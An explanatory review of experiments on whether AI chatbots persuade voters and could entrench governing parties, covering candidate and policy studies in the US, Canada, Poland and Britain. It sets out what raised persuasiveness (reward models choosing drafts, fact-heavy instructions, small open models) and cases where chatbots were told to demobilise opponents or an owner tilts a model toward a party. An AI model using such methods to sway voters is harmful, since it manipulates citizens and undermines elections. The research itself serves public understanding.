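# AI persuasion and political entrenchment: whether AI systems can shift voters and policy preferences, and whom that could keep in power

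## What is being claimed, and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Most research on it now concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots. LLMs learn from text and produce text in reply. A chatbot can argue with one person, answer their objections as they come up, and hold a great many such conversations at once. Campaigns, governments and companies have long paid for persuasion, but some researchers fear that AI persuasion could help whoever controls it stay in power.

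A governing party that wants the public to favour it at the next two elections could pay a firm to run a chatbot that exchanges text messages with voters about prices, schools and the party's record. The party would then be the deployer, the one who directs an AI system at an audience. Or the party might do nothing, while the owner of a chatbot that millions of people already use for homework and recipes wants the party to stay in office and trains the chatbot to speak of it a little more warmly. That owner is a supplier, who builds and controls the model, and in this case also deploys it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) says that influence could concentrate with either deployers or suppliers. In both cases, the questions are whether the chatbot can change enough votes and whether that would keep the party in office longer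 than it would otherwise have lasted.

The worry that AI persuasion could concentrate power predates most of the evidence. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that AI would shift persuasive power towards the people best able to use it, much as the internet had favoured certain politicians. If anyone can buy persuasion from a commercial provider, money may be enough to gain this advantage. If the law keeps commercial actors out, the advantage may pass to states or criminals. *Polarization by Design* (2025) formally models elites who care about future contests over policy and face public preferences that are sticky and expensive to change. As AI makes changing those preferences cheaper, elites can increasingly choose public opinion instead of treating it as a fixed limit. This theoretical result applies to the world only to the extent that the cost of persuasion really falls.

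Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Conversation with an AI system changes the opinions of the people who take part.
2. The change lasts, and it affects votes or other action.
3. The deployer can reach enough people.
4. Rivals cannot cancel the effect.
5. The gain makes the deployer harder to remove afterwards.

Experiments can test premises 1 to 3. Researchers can pay people to talk with a chatbot, question them again months later, and count how many strangers respond to an invitation to chat. Hardly anyone has tested premises 4 and 5. Testing premise 4 would require rival campaigns to use the technology on the same electorate and adjust to each other. Testing premise 5 would take at least two elections and several years. Even Hackenburg and colleagues, whose study included 18,978 conversations, leave to future work how often AI persuasion would replace persuasion that people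 would have encountered anyway.

### What counts as entrenchment

Here, entrenchment means a gain in standing that makes its holder harder to remove, outvote or outcompete later. This is close to the meaning that Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give for the legal literature, which is that political change has become harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. They point out that winning is only the first step and that the challenge is to make victories "stay won".

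Political entrenchment can be formal or functional. Formal entrenchment changes the rules of elections or lawmaking, as when a party redraws electoral districts, restricts the right to vote, or tries to pass a law that no later legislature may repeal. Functional entrenchment gets the same result without changing those rules. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republican-dominated legislature sharply cut collective bargaining for public-sector unions, which generally mobilise Democratic voters, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Franklin Roosevelt wanted Social Security, the American public pension, to create defenders who would make its repeal politically impossible. Entrenchment by chatbot would also be functional, since it needs no new election law.

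Levinson and Sachs admit that once functional methods count as entrenchment, it becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary politics. Almost anything a successful government does might help it at the next election, so the definition should also say what entrenchment excludes.

Winning one election is not entrenchment. Wolfe, in *The Eternal Power Elite*, a review of Paul Starr's book on entrenchment, writes that in a normal democracy somebody assembles a majority and passes laws, and the losers are not vanquished. A party that wins an election with the help of a chatbot and then faces its rivals on the same terms as before four years later has gained a term in office. That is a large prize, and the party may use the term to entrench itself by other means, but the persuasion alone has not entrenched it.

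The definition also excludes popularity that a government earns by performance, because voters who re-elect a government when wages rise can drop it when wages fall. Support would point to entrenchment if it survived a record that would otherwise have cost the government its majority. The definition does not depend on whether the persuasion is honest, since a chatbot could entrench a party with true statements if it reliably left out the awkward ones.

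The definition also excludes lobbying and campaign donations by AI companies. These may win the companies favourable laws and may even entrench them, but they work through money and legislators, as an oil company's donations do, so they provide no evidence about whether a chatbot can change a voter's mind.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure how a conversation affects opinions by comparing groups, because they cannot observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the conversation.

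The policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues illustrate the procedure. Participants first rated their agreement with a stance on British policy, using three items on scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI system instructed to persuade them, with a human persuader, or, in the control group, with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same stance again. The persuasion effect is the difference in average final rating between a group that talked with a persuader and the control group, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

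Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured, so a later gap between them must come from the conversation or from chance. The control group also chats with a machine for some minutes and answers the same questions twice, so the effects of doing those things can't be mistaken for persuasion.

In an invented example, 2,000 people rate the statement that the governing party deserves another term on a 0 to 100 scale, and are randomly split into two groups of 1,000. Both groups average 48 beforehand. After the conversations, the chatbot group averages 55 and the control group 50. The chatbot group rose by 7, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because the government had a good day in the news. The persuasion effect is therefore 5 percentage points (pp). If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the margin of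 error is about 2.2 points at the usual 95% confidence level. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first cuts the margin to about 1.3 points.

A five-point rise in a party's average rating on a 0 to 100 scale does not show how many people would change their vote. The average could rise that much if every participant rated the party five points higher and none changed their vote, or if one in twenty went from 0 to 100 and the rest stayed the same. Election studies therefore also measure vote intention, which is how people tell researchers they would vote and may differ from how they actually vote. If 40% of the control group and 42% of the chatbot group say they would vote for the party, the effect on vote intention is 2 percentage points (pp), or two more people in every hundred.

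If participants in these experiments who dislike the argument quit before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of participants quit before the second rating. Dropout was uneven across conditions in two of the studies, but the main comparison between AI and human persuaders held when the researchers accounted for this.

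A cheaper method is to ask raters how persuasive a message seems to them, but it does not work well. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which perceived persuasiveness rarely tracked the actual change in attitudes. It also criticizes OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when assessing its o1 model.

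### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues take up a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*: a person must receive a political message before accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion have studied only acceptance, under forced exposure, meaning that researchers pay or require people to take in the message. A voter at home can close the chatbot window without reading it.

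The distinction changes the estimate considerably. If the invented effect on vote intention is 2 pp, one adult in twenty has the conversation, and half the effect remains on election day, the gain across the electorate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 pp, or one vote in 2,000. If half of all adults had the conversation, the gain would be one vote in 200, and some close elections have been decided by less. Because the argument multiplies the values of its first three premises, it fails if any of them is near zero, but a modest effect might be enough if the audience is enormous. This is one reason to treat the owner of a popular chatbot separately from a party that has to find an audience.

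### What campaigns achieved before chatbots

Political scientists had spent two decades measuring ordinary campaign persuasion before anyone tried it with an LLM, and the results were discouraging for campaigners. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. These experiments randomly assign which voters receive a real campaign's leaflet, phone call or knock on the door. The average effects differ sharply by type of election and by timing.

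| Setting (Kalla and Broockman) | Average effect on vote choice, pp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact within two months of election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
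| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

The effect in the first row is about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the authors' most optimistic reading, though their best estimate is zero. The figure for primaries is less certain than it looks because its interval includes zero, while the figure for ballot measures is much more certain.

Their own studies are the most relevant to acceptance, because the voters in them certainly received the message. Canvassers from Working America, a labour-affiliated organisation, visited people who had already answered a long survey. Once the right person came to the door, the canvasser delivered either the political script or a placebo script on another subject, and the researchers compared only people whom the canvassers had reached. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September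 raised support for the Democratic candidate by roughly 6 percentage points when measured straight away, but the effect on the same voters was zero by election day.

The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 pp in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, which suggests that bad canvassing was not the problem. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, most voters can learn what they want to know from a candidate's party, and by the last weeks they have heard the rest from the media. Voters in a primary or a ballot measure have no such label to guide them. If Kalla and Broockman are right, the governing party in the opening example is trying to persuade voters in the kind of election where it is hardest, and an AI experiment on an obscure policy will overstate how much the same chatbot could shift votes between two well-known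 parties.

Kalla and Broockman do find exceptions, which they treat as tentative. Persuasion seemed to work when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign spent heavily on identifying voters who would object to them. Their studies also mostly measure the effect of a single contact, and they concede that many contacts might have a cumulative effect that a single contact does not show. This limitation matters more for a chatbot that people consult every day than for a canvasser who calls once.

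Their design also matters for premise 4. Each experiment measures the effect of one more message while everything else in the campaign stays the same. Cancellation between rival campaigns, a common explanation for weak campaign effects, cannot explain these results, because a rival who does not know which voters are in the treatment group cannot reply to them alone. Likewise, a chatbot study that finds a large effect measures what the chatbot adds when the other side does nothing new. It does not measure how much of that effect would remain if the other side used a chatbot too.

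Television advertising gives a second baseline. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people, run during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned members of a national sample to watch either one or two current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo. On average, the campaign advertisements moved the rating of the candidate they targeted by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved vote intention by 0.7 pp, too little to distinguish from zero.

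Between 91% and 96% of those who saw a campaign advertisement reported seeing it afterwards, according to the corrected figure in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, so they had received the message. The average effect was small, and no group stood out as easily swayed. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about alike, as did people inside and outside the battleground states, and attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. A later field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed advertisements more than 1.1 million times, measured actual Democratic vote share by precinct, and again found a small effect.

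Coppock and colleagues warn that publishing only striking results can mislead any young field of research. Estimates from single experiments with 1,000 people vary widely around the true value, and a few of their 59 experiments gave results that looked large in one direction or the other. If journals had published only those few, readers would have concluded that advertising has powerful effects under special conditions, and theorists would have tried to explain those conditions.

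## How far conversations with AI move opinions of candidates and policies

In the first experiments on persuasion by language models, participants read a single text and then answered questions. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write articles making the same claims as articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that AI-written messages changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax about as much as messages written by ordinary people did.

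Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can reply when the reader objects. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this adds to persuasion. The study is separate from Hackenburg's later comparison of AI with expert humans (2026). Some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others held a conversation with the same model. The message raised agreement with a political statement by 6.1 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group, and the conversation raised it by about 3 points more. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. For both models, the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

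### Three national elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested conversation on a harder problem, changing opinions of well-known candidates. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0, for Kamala Harris, to 100, for Donald Trump. They were randomly assigned to name either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. Each then discussed that subject for up to three rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or for Trump. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

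The researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 with 1,530 people before the Canadian federal election, using chatbots that argued for either the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki for president. In both countries, each conversation was about the policy issue the participant cared about most.

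None of the three election experiments had a neutral conversation as a control. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with one candidate's chatbot with people who had talked with the other's, so the gap between the two groups is the sum of both chatbots' effects. For example, if a pro-Harris chatbot moves its audience 1.4 points towards Harris and a pro-Trump chatbot moves its audience 1.5 points towards Trump, the gap is 2.9 points. If the two chatbots are about equally persuasive, each one's effect relative to a control is about half the gap.

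| Election (Lin and colleagues) | Gap in preference, points on the 0–100 scale (95% interval) | Gap in stated vote, pp of participants |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1; Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4; Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5; Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for people who talked with a chatbot given the researchers' standard instructions. Other groups in those countries talked with chatbots given altered instructions, and some of these chatbots were much less persuasive.

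The last column reports what participants said they would do if the election were held that day. In the American experiment, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 pp higher after the pro-Harris conversations than after the pro-Trump ones. Comparing participants' answers before and after the conversations gives a rough estimate of each chatbot's effect. The stated Harris vote rose 2.1 pp with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the stated Trump vote rose 1.4 pp with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the corresponding rises were 5.0 pp for Carney and 7.2 pp for Poilievre.

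Polish voters also said how they would vote in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, which took place two weeks after the first round. The gaps in these answers were larger, at 11.4 percentage points for the Trzaskowski vote and 13.3 percentage points for the Nawrocki vote.

### Supporters and opponents

The chatbots changed preferences mostly among people who had started on the other side, partly because committed supporters had little room to move further towards their own candidate. Someone who begins at 97 on the Harris–Trump scale can move only 3 points towards Trump but 97 towards Harris. In the US, the gap between the two chatbots was also somewhat wider among participants who leaned towards Trump. The regression estimates imply a gap of about 3.7 points for people one standard deviation closer to Trump than the average, and 2.1 points for people one standard deviation closer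 to Harris. Given the limited room at each end of the scale, the most likely explanation is that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters more than the pro-Trump one moved Harris supporters. The evidence for this difference is much weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten people who had first chosen the other candidate changed their stated vote, according to the replies to reviewers in the published peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the paper's title in manuscript). This figure compares the same people before and after the conversation. Someone who starts as a Poilievre voter can only stay or leave, so any slip or passing doubt in the second answer counts as leaving. The gaps in the table do not have this problem, because such slips would occur in both groups.

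The American experiment also found that people who already supported the chatbot's candidate became more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot put their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked with the pro-Harris one, and for Harris supporters the difference was 2.1 points. The median participant already claimed to be 100% certain to vote, so most had little room to rise. Among those below 100%, the differences were 4.0 and 5.2 points.

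The researchers also told the chatbots to discourage opponents from voting, but stated turnout among opponents barely changed and, if anything, rose slightly. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that chatbots could suppress turnout, although the instruction was awkward. As the referees Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu pointed out, the chatbot had to persuade a Harris supporter to back Trump and also discourage the same person from voting.

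The rise in turnout among supporters also did not appear consistently in other countries. In Canada, neither chatbot produced a statistically significant increase in its own side's stated intention to vote. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, but Nawrocki's did not.

### A ballot measure on psychedelics

In the week before the November 2024 election, Lin and colleagues also tested opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The 501 participants had no party signal as clear as the label beside a presidential candidate's name.

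Participants who already strongly opposed or supported the measure had little room to move further in that direction, so the researchers assigned chatbots according to each person's first answer. The 99 strong opponents either talked with a chatbot that argued for the measure or went into a control group, and the 209 strong supporters either talked with one that argued against it or went into a control group. The 193 people in between talked with one chatbot or the other.

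The chatbot arguing in favour raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but this group was small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 6.0 to 23.7. The chatbot arguing against lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. Among people between these two groups, the gap between the two chatbots was 22.7 points, or about 11 points in each direction if split evenly. That is several times the effect the same researchers found for Harris and Trump.

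### Why Americans moved less on their presidential candidates

Lin and colleagues suggest that American participants had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. This fits the finding that American voters were very persuadable on the ballot measure, and the contrast Kalla and Broockman found between primaries and general elections. Kalla and Broockman attribute that contrast to party labels, but Canadian and Polish voters have party labels too. If labels were the whole explanation, opinions of Carney and Poilievre should have been about as hard to shift as opinions of Harris and Trump.

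Some of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed. Half of the American conversations were about a candidate's personal qualities, and these persuaded less. The regression estimates imply a gap between the chatbots of about 3.8 points on policy and about 2 points on character. The Canadian and Polish conversations were all about policy, so the fair comparison is between 3.8 points in the United States and 10 in Canada and Poland, which is still a large difference. One referee wondered whether polarisation or the number of parties could explain it, but one experiment in each of three countries is too little evidence to tell.

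Within countries, the researchers looked for which people were easier to persuade. Gender, education and race made no clear difference. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, while those more involved in politics were persuaded less, and there were some signs that older people were too. These results come from exploratory searches through many characteristics, so they are tentative. People least involved in politics may also be the least likely to start a political conversation with a chatbot.

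### What the referees doubted

*Nature*'s referees first saw a paper with only the American experiments. One thought a shift of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale was too small to support claims about election outcomes, particularly in a national contest full of competing messages. The authors replied with results on how participants said they would vote and with new experiments in Canada and Poland, which they took as evidence that such chatbots could meaningfully influence elections if deployed at scale. The new experiments answer the suspicion that the American result was a fluke, but the American effect is still 2 to 3 points, and the authors warn against generalising from US presidential politics.

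The same referee objected that people on survey panels who agree to talk politics with an AI may be unusually open to it, and that in a real campaign they would have other things to do. The authors accepted this and added a passage saying that getting voters to engage, especially the other side's, would be a major challenge for any campaign.

Much of the argument was about statistics. The referee counted more than 40 models of different outcomes in the supplement. At the usual 5% threshold, 40 tests will produce two significant results on average even when there are no real effects. The researchers replied that they had registered only one or two main outcomes in advance for each experiment, and that correcting for multiple tests does not change the size of an effect. They were right about the main results, which are far beyond any reasonable threshold in all three elections. The referee's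 objection is stronger for the secondary findings, such as the difference between policy and character. The researchers eventually added figures that control the rate of false discoveries, which satisfied the referee.

Nai and Vargiu, who signed their referee report and later wrote *Nature*'s commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, questioned the scale used to measure preference between Harris and Trump. A score of 50 could mean that a participant liked both candidates, disliked both or did not care. They also asked whether forcing a choice between the two inflated the effect by making people compare them, though they conceded that a ballot paper does the same. Another referee observed that a partisan gives up nothing by moving from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had changed sides. The stated-vote figures are the best evidence on that question, and they show that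 some did.

### Opinions on policy in Britain

Hackenburg and colleagues ran far larger experiments on policy, three studies in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for stances that the researchers had chosen in advance and balanced politically. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

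Unlike the candidate experiments, these experiments included a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so the measured effects don't need to be halved. The conversations raised agreement with the stance by an average of 9.4 percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale, and by 15.2 points among participants who had initially disagreed with it.

A higher estimate, 26.1 pp, has attracted more attention. It applies only to the most persuasive set-up and to people who disagreed at first. Across all participants, the same set-up had an effect of 15.9 pp. The researchers had varied the model, its instructions, its training and what it knew about the participant. They used part of the data to identify the most persuasive combinations and the rest to estimate the effect of those combinations. Using the same data for both steps would tend to overstate the effect, because the best performer among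 many conditions has usually also been lucky.

| Effect on agreement, pp on the 0–100 scale (Hackenburg and colleagues) | All participants | Those who disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Average set-up | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Most persuasive set-up | 15.9 | 26.1 |

An effect of 26 points would move a participant from 25, a fairly clear disagreement, to 51, just past the middle of the scale. That is closer to making an opponent undecided than to making them an enthusiast. It is still a very large effect for political persuasion, and a deployer who cared about the result would presumably look for the most persuasive set-up rather than the average one.

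The participants were not a representative sample of the British population. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their main results to match the census for age, sex and education and got much the same results. Reweighting cannot correct for the possibility that people who take paid surveys pay closer attention to an argument than other people of the same age, sex and education. The average effect over 707 issues is also a poor guide to the effect on any one of them. Most people have never thought hard about most policies, and people are easier to persuade when they don't already have an opinion.

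Halving the gaps in the candidate experiments makes the immediate effects roughly comparable. Chatbots moved Americans' preference between Harris and Trump by about 1.4 points, Canadians' and Poles' preference between their leading candidates by about 5, and Britons' agreement with a policy by about 9. The experiments used different models, samples and questions, so the exact ratios mean little, but the order is what one would have predicted from two decades of campaign research. For a governing party seeking re-election, the first two figures are more relevant than the third, and the 26-point figure is hardly relevant.

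### Chatbots compared with advertisements

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports in its abstract that AI dialogues had larger effects on candidate preference than video advertisements typically do. Chen and colleagues, however, found chatbots no more persuasive than videos or real campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants.

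The two claims rest on different kinds of comparison. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people in one experiment to a chatbot or an advertisement, so the two groups were similar and answered the same questions. Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements that other researchers had tested in other years and on other scales, so a difference in results may come from the medium or from anything else that differed between the studies.

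How the effect is expressed also matters. The 2016 advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved a candidate's rating by a little over 1 point in 100 against a placebo. Half of the American gap in Lin and colleagues' experiment is about 1.4 points. The scales differ, since one rates a single candidate and the other sets two against each other, but on this reckoning the chatbot and the advertisements had similar effects. Lin and colleagues write that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US presidential race. The Canadian and Polish results look unusual, but those experiments did not test an advertisement for comparison.

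Differences between chatbots could explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the British experiments, chatbots instructed to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 pp, against 8.3 pp for those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 pp, although the researchers believe them to be about equal in size and to differ only in their later training. Two competent teams could therefore get results several points apart because they chose different models and instructions. A finding that a chatbot and an advertisement are equally persuasive also goes out of date quickly, because the advertisement stays the same while developers keep changing the models. Lin and colleagues, however, detected no difference between the three models they used in Canada, though this is weak evidence that the models were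 equally persuasive, since the margins of error were about 6 points either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversation persuades more than a static message is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings. The static message in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was 200 words of text. A professional video with music and faces may well persuade better than that, so a chatbot could be more persuasive than the text and still only equal the video.

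Finally, forced exposure makes both advertisements and chatbots look more persuasive than they would be outside a study. The exaggeration is possibly greater for chatbots, because a conversation takes minutes of effort, while watching an advertisement only requires not looking away. Hackenburg and colleagues say that perhaps the most important limit on their results is that they do not know how many people would keep up a long, fact-filled political discussion outside a survey. Equal effects under forced exposure therefore do not show which would win more votes for the same money.

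### Do participants say what researchers want to hear?

All of these experiments rely on self-reports, and in most of them participants can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. A participant rates a candidate, listens to several minutes of praise for that candidate, and then rates the candidate again. Some might raise their rating out of politeness, or because they think a paid participant should show some response. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics.

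The best evidence that participants weren't just being polite comes from experiments in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. Participants who talked with these chatbots had the same reason to be polite, since they also knew that an AI was trying to persuade them and answered the same questions. Yet the gap between the two candidates' chatbots was 4.2 points in Canada, compared with 10.0 when the chatbots could use facts and evidence, and 2.2 points in Poland, compared with 9.9. If politeness added the same amount to every conversation, it could account for no more than those smaller gaps.

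That reasoning is flawed because politeness may depend on how good the case was. A person may feel that a good case deserves a few points but that vague compliments about a politician don't. But someone who moves because the case was good is close to having been persuaded, and it's hard to distinguish that kind of politeness from persuasion.

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments is also hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers, because they could not have known which version the researchers expected to do better. A wish to please also does not obviously explain why the effect was three times as large among Canadians as among Americans.

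Participants in the ballot-measure experiment also answered questions about related subjects, which provides a further check. Among people without strong views, the gap between those who talked to one chatbot and those who talked to the other was 22.7 points on the measure itself, 16.1 points on legalising psychedelics in general and 8.9 points on legalising drugs. The gap on cannabis was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no gap on whether the states or the federal government should decide drug policy. Opinions moved most on the questions closest to the conversation, as they should if people had taken in the arguments. Participants who were only trying to be helpful might have produced a similar pattern, but they would have had to judge fairly precisely how far to move on each question.

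Part of the effect remained in follow-up surveys a month later, although people can remember an earlier answer and repeat it. Behaviour would be a stronger test, but Lin and colleagues deliberately gave it up by telling participants the purpose of the study before election day, because they did not want to change anyone's vote.

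## Why AI persuades, and how it compares with skilled people

In the British policy experiments, the most persuasive set-up had an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average one. Hackenburg and colleagues designed the experiments to find out what causes such differences. Some of the 19 models they tested were open, meaning anyone can download and retrain them, and others were closed products of companies such as OpenAI. Training and instructions mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual, which have been the focus of popular fears.

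| What the researchers compared (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Gain in persuasion effect, pp on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the first training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies, company models | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be zero) |
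| An instruction to use facts against a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant against none | 0.4 |

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing used in its first training, when it learns to predict text. Because each tenfold increase adds the same amount, a model with a hundred times the computing of the leading models of 2025 would gain only about 3.2 pp, on a base of 10.6. The effect of size is easiest to isolate in the open models, because the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. Among those models, the estimate was slightly higher, at 1.8 pp for each tenfold increase. Size made no reliable difference among the companies' models, which had different, undisclosed training. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, probably took about twelve times as much computing to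 train as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, but its effect was 9.1 pp, compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o.

After its initial training, a model goes through post-training, which teaches it to behave in a chosen way. The changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 raised its persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from making a model 100 times larger. Outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible, or whether anyone at OpenAI intended the effect.

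Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In the simpler one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study, but this barely made the models more persuasive.

The other used a reward model, a second model that only gives scores. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved, so that it could predict that movement from the conversation up to a given point.

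Suppose a participant objects that a carbon tax would hurt poor families. The persuading model drafts at least 12 replies. One might cite a rebate scheme, another might give figures for household bills, and a third might offer sympathy and a question. The reward model takes the conversation so far with each draft added and predicts how persuasive each version will be. The participant sees only the highest-scoring draft. The process repeats with new drafts at each turn. The method only filters the persuading model's drafts and does not train the model itself.

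Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the reward model helped the companies' models less because those models write more uniform drafts, which left it less to choose from. They also think their result understates what the method could do. All the drafts at a given turn followed the same instructions, so the reward model could not, for example, choose a story over a set of statistics.

There were eight kinds of instructions. One told the model to supply plenty of good facts and evidence. Others told it to use stories, to show that people like the participant already agreed, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to argue in the style of a British parliamentary debate. Another told it to draw out the participant's views at length before making any argument, a method campaigners call deep canvassing. The seventh described all six of these strategies and let the model choose, and the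 eighth simply told it to be persuasive.

Instructing the AI to use facts worked best. The next-best instruction beat the bare request to persuade by 1.4 percentage points, and both deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the bare request. Human canvassers have produced lasting changes in attitudes through long personal conversations, so deep canvassing may be a sound method that AI uses badly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI less empathic than a person.

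Personal data made little difference to persuasion, however the researchers used it. They tried adding the participant's initial rating and reasons to the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included such details, and giving the details to the reward model. In the last two methods, the details included age, education, ideology and party. No method added more than 1 percentage point in any study. This goes against the fears that followed the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's claims to have targeted individual voters in 2016. But even without personal data, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections during the conversation. The experiments measured only what a small amount of personal data added to that, and a company that holds years of someone's private chats has much more to work with.

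### What small models mean for access

Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, is far smaller than GPT-4o, and models of its kind can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues report that using a reward model to choose its replies raised its persuasive effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid any safeguards the large companies place in their own. On this evidence, neither a governing party nor its rivals would need a friendly AI company to obtain a chatbot as persuasive as a recent commercial one.

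The small model wrote the drafts, but a reward model chose among them. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone who wanted to do the same without OpenAI's cooperation would need a capable open model as the judge, and the experiments did not test one. They would also need tens of thousands of conversations with people who had stated their opinions before and after.

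Such data may be harder to get than the model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who later compared AI with skilled people in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, withheld all but 24 of their transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work. Most of the transcripts contain personal data, and the researchers add that transcripts marked with each person's change of opinion could be used to train persuasion models. A large campaign or a state could pay to collect its own conversations, but a lone extremist with a laptop probably couldn't and would need somebody to leak a trained reward model.

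### Many facts, some of them false

Because the instruction to use facts succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether or not they are true. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of human fact-checkers on a sample. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

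Across the eight kinds of instruction, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so this is better evidence than a comparison between talkative and terse persuaders. It still can't isolate the effect of the number of facts, because an instruction to use facts may also change an argument's tone and structure.

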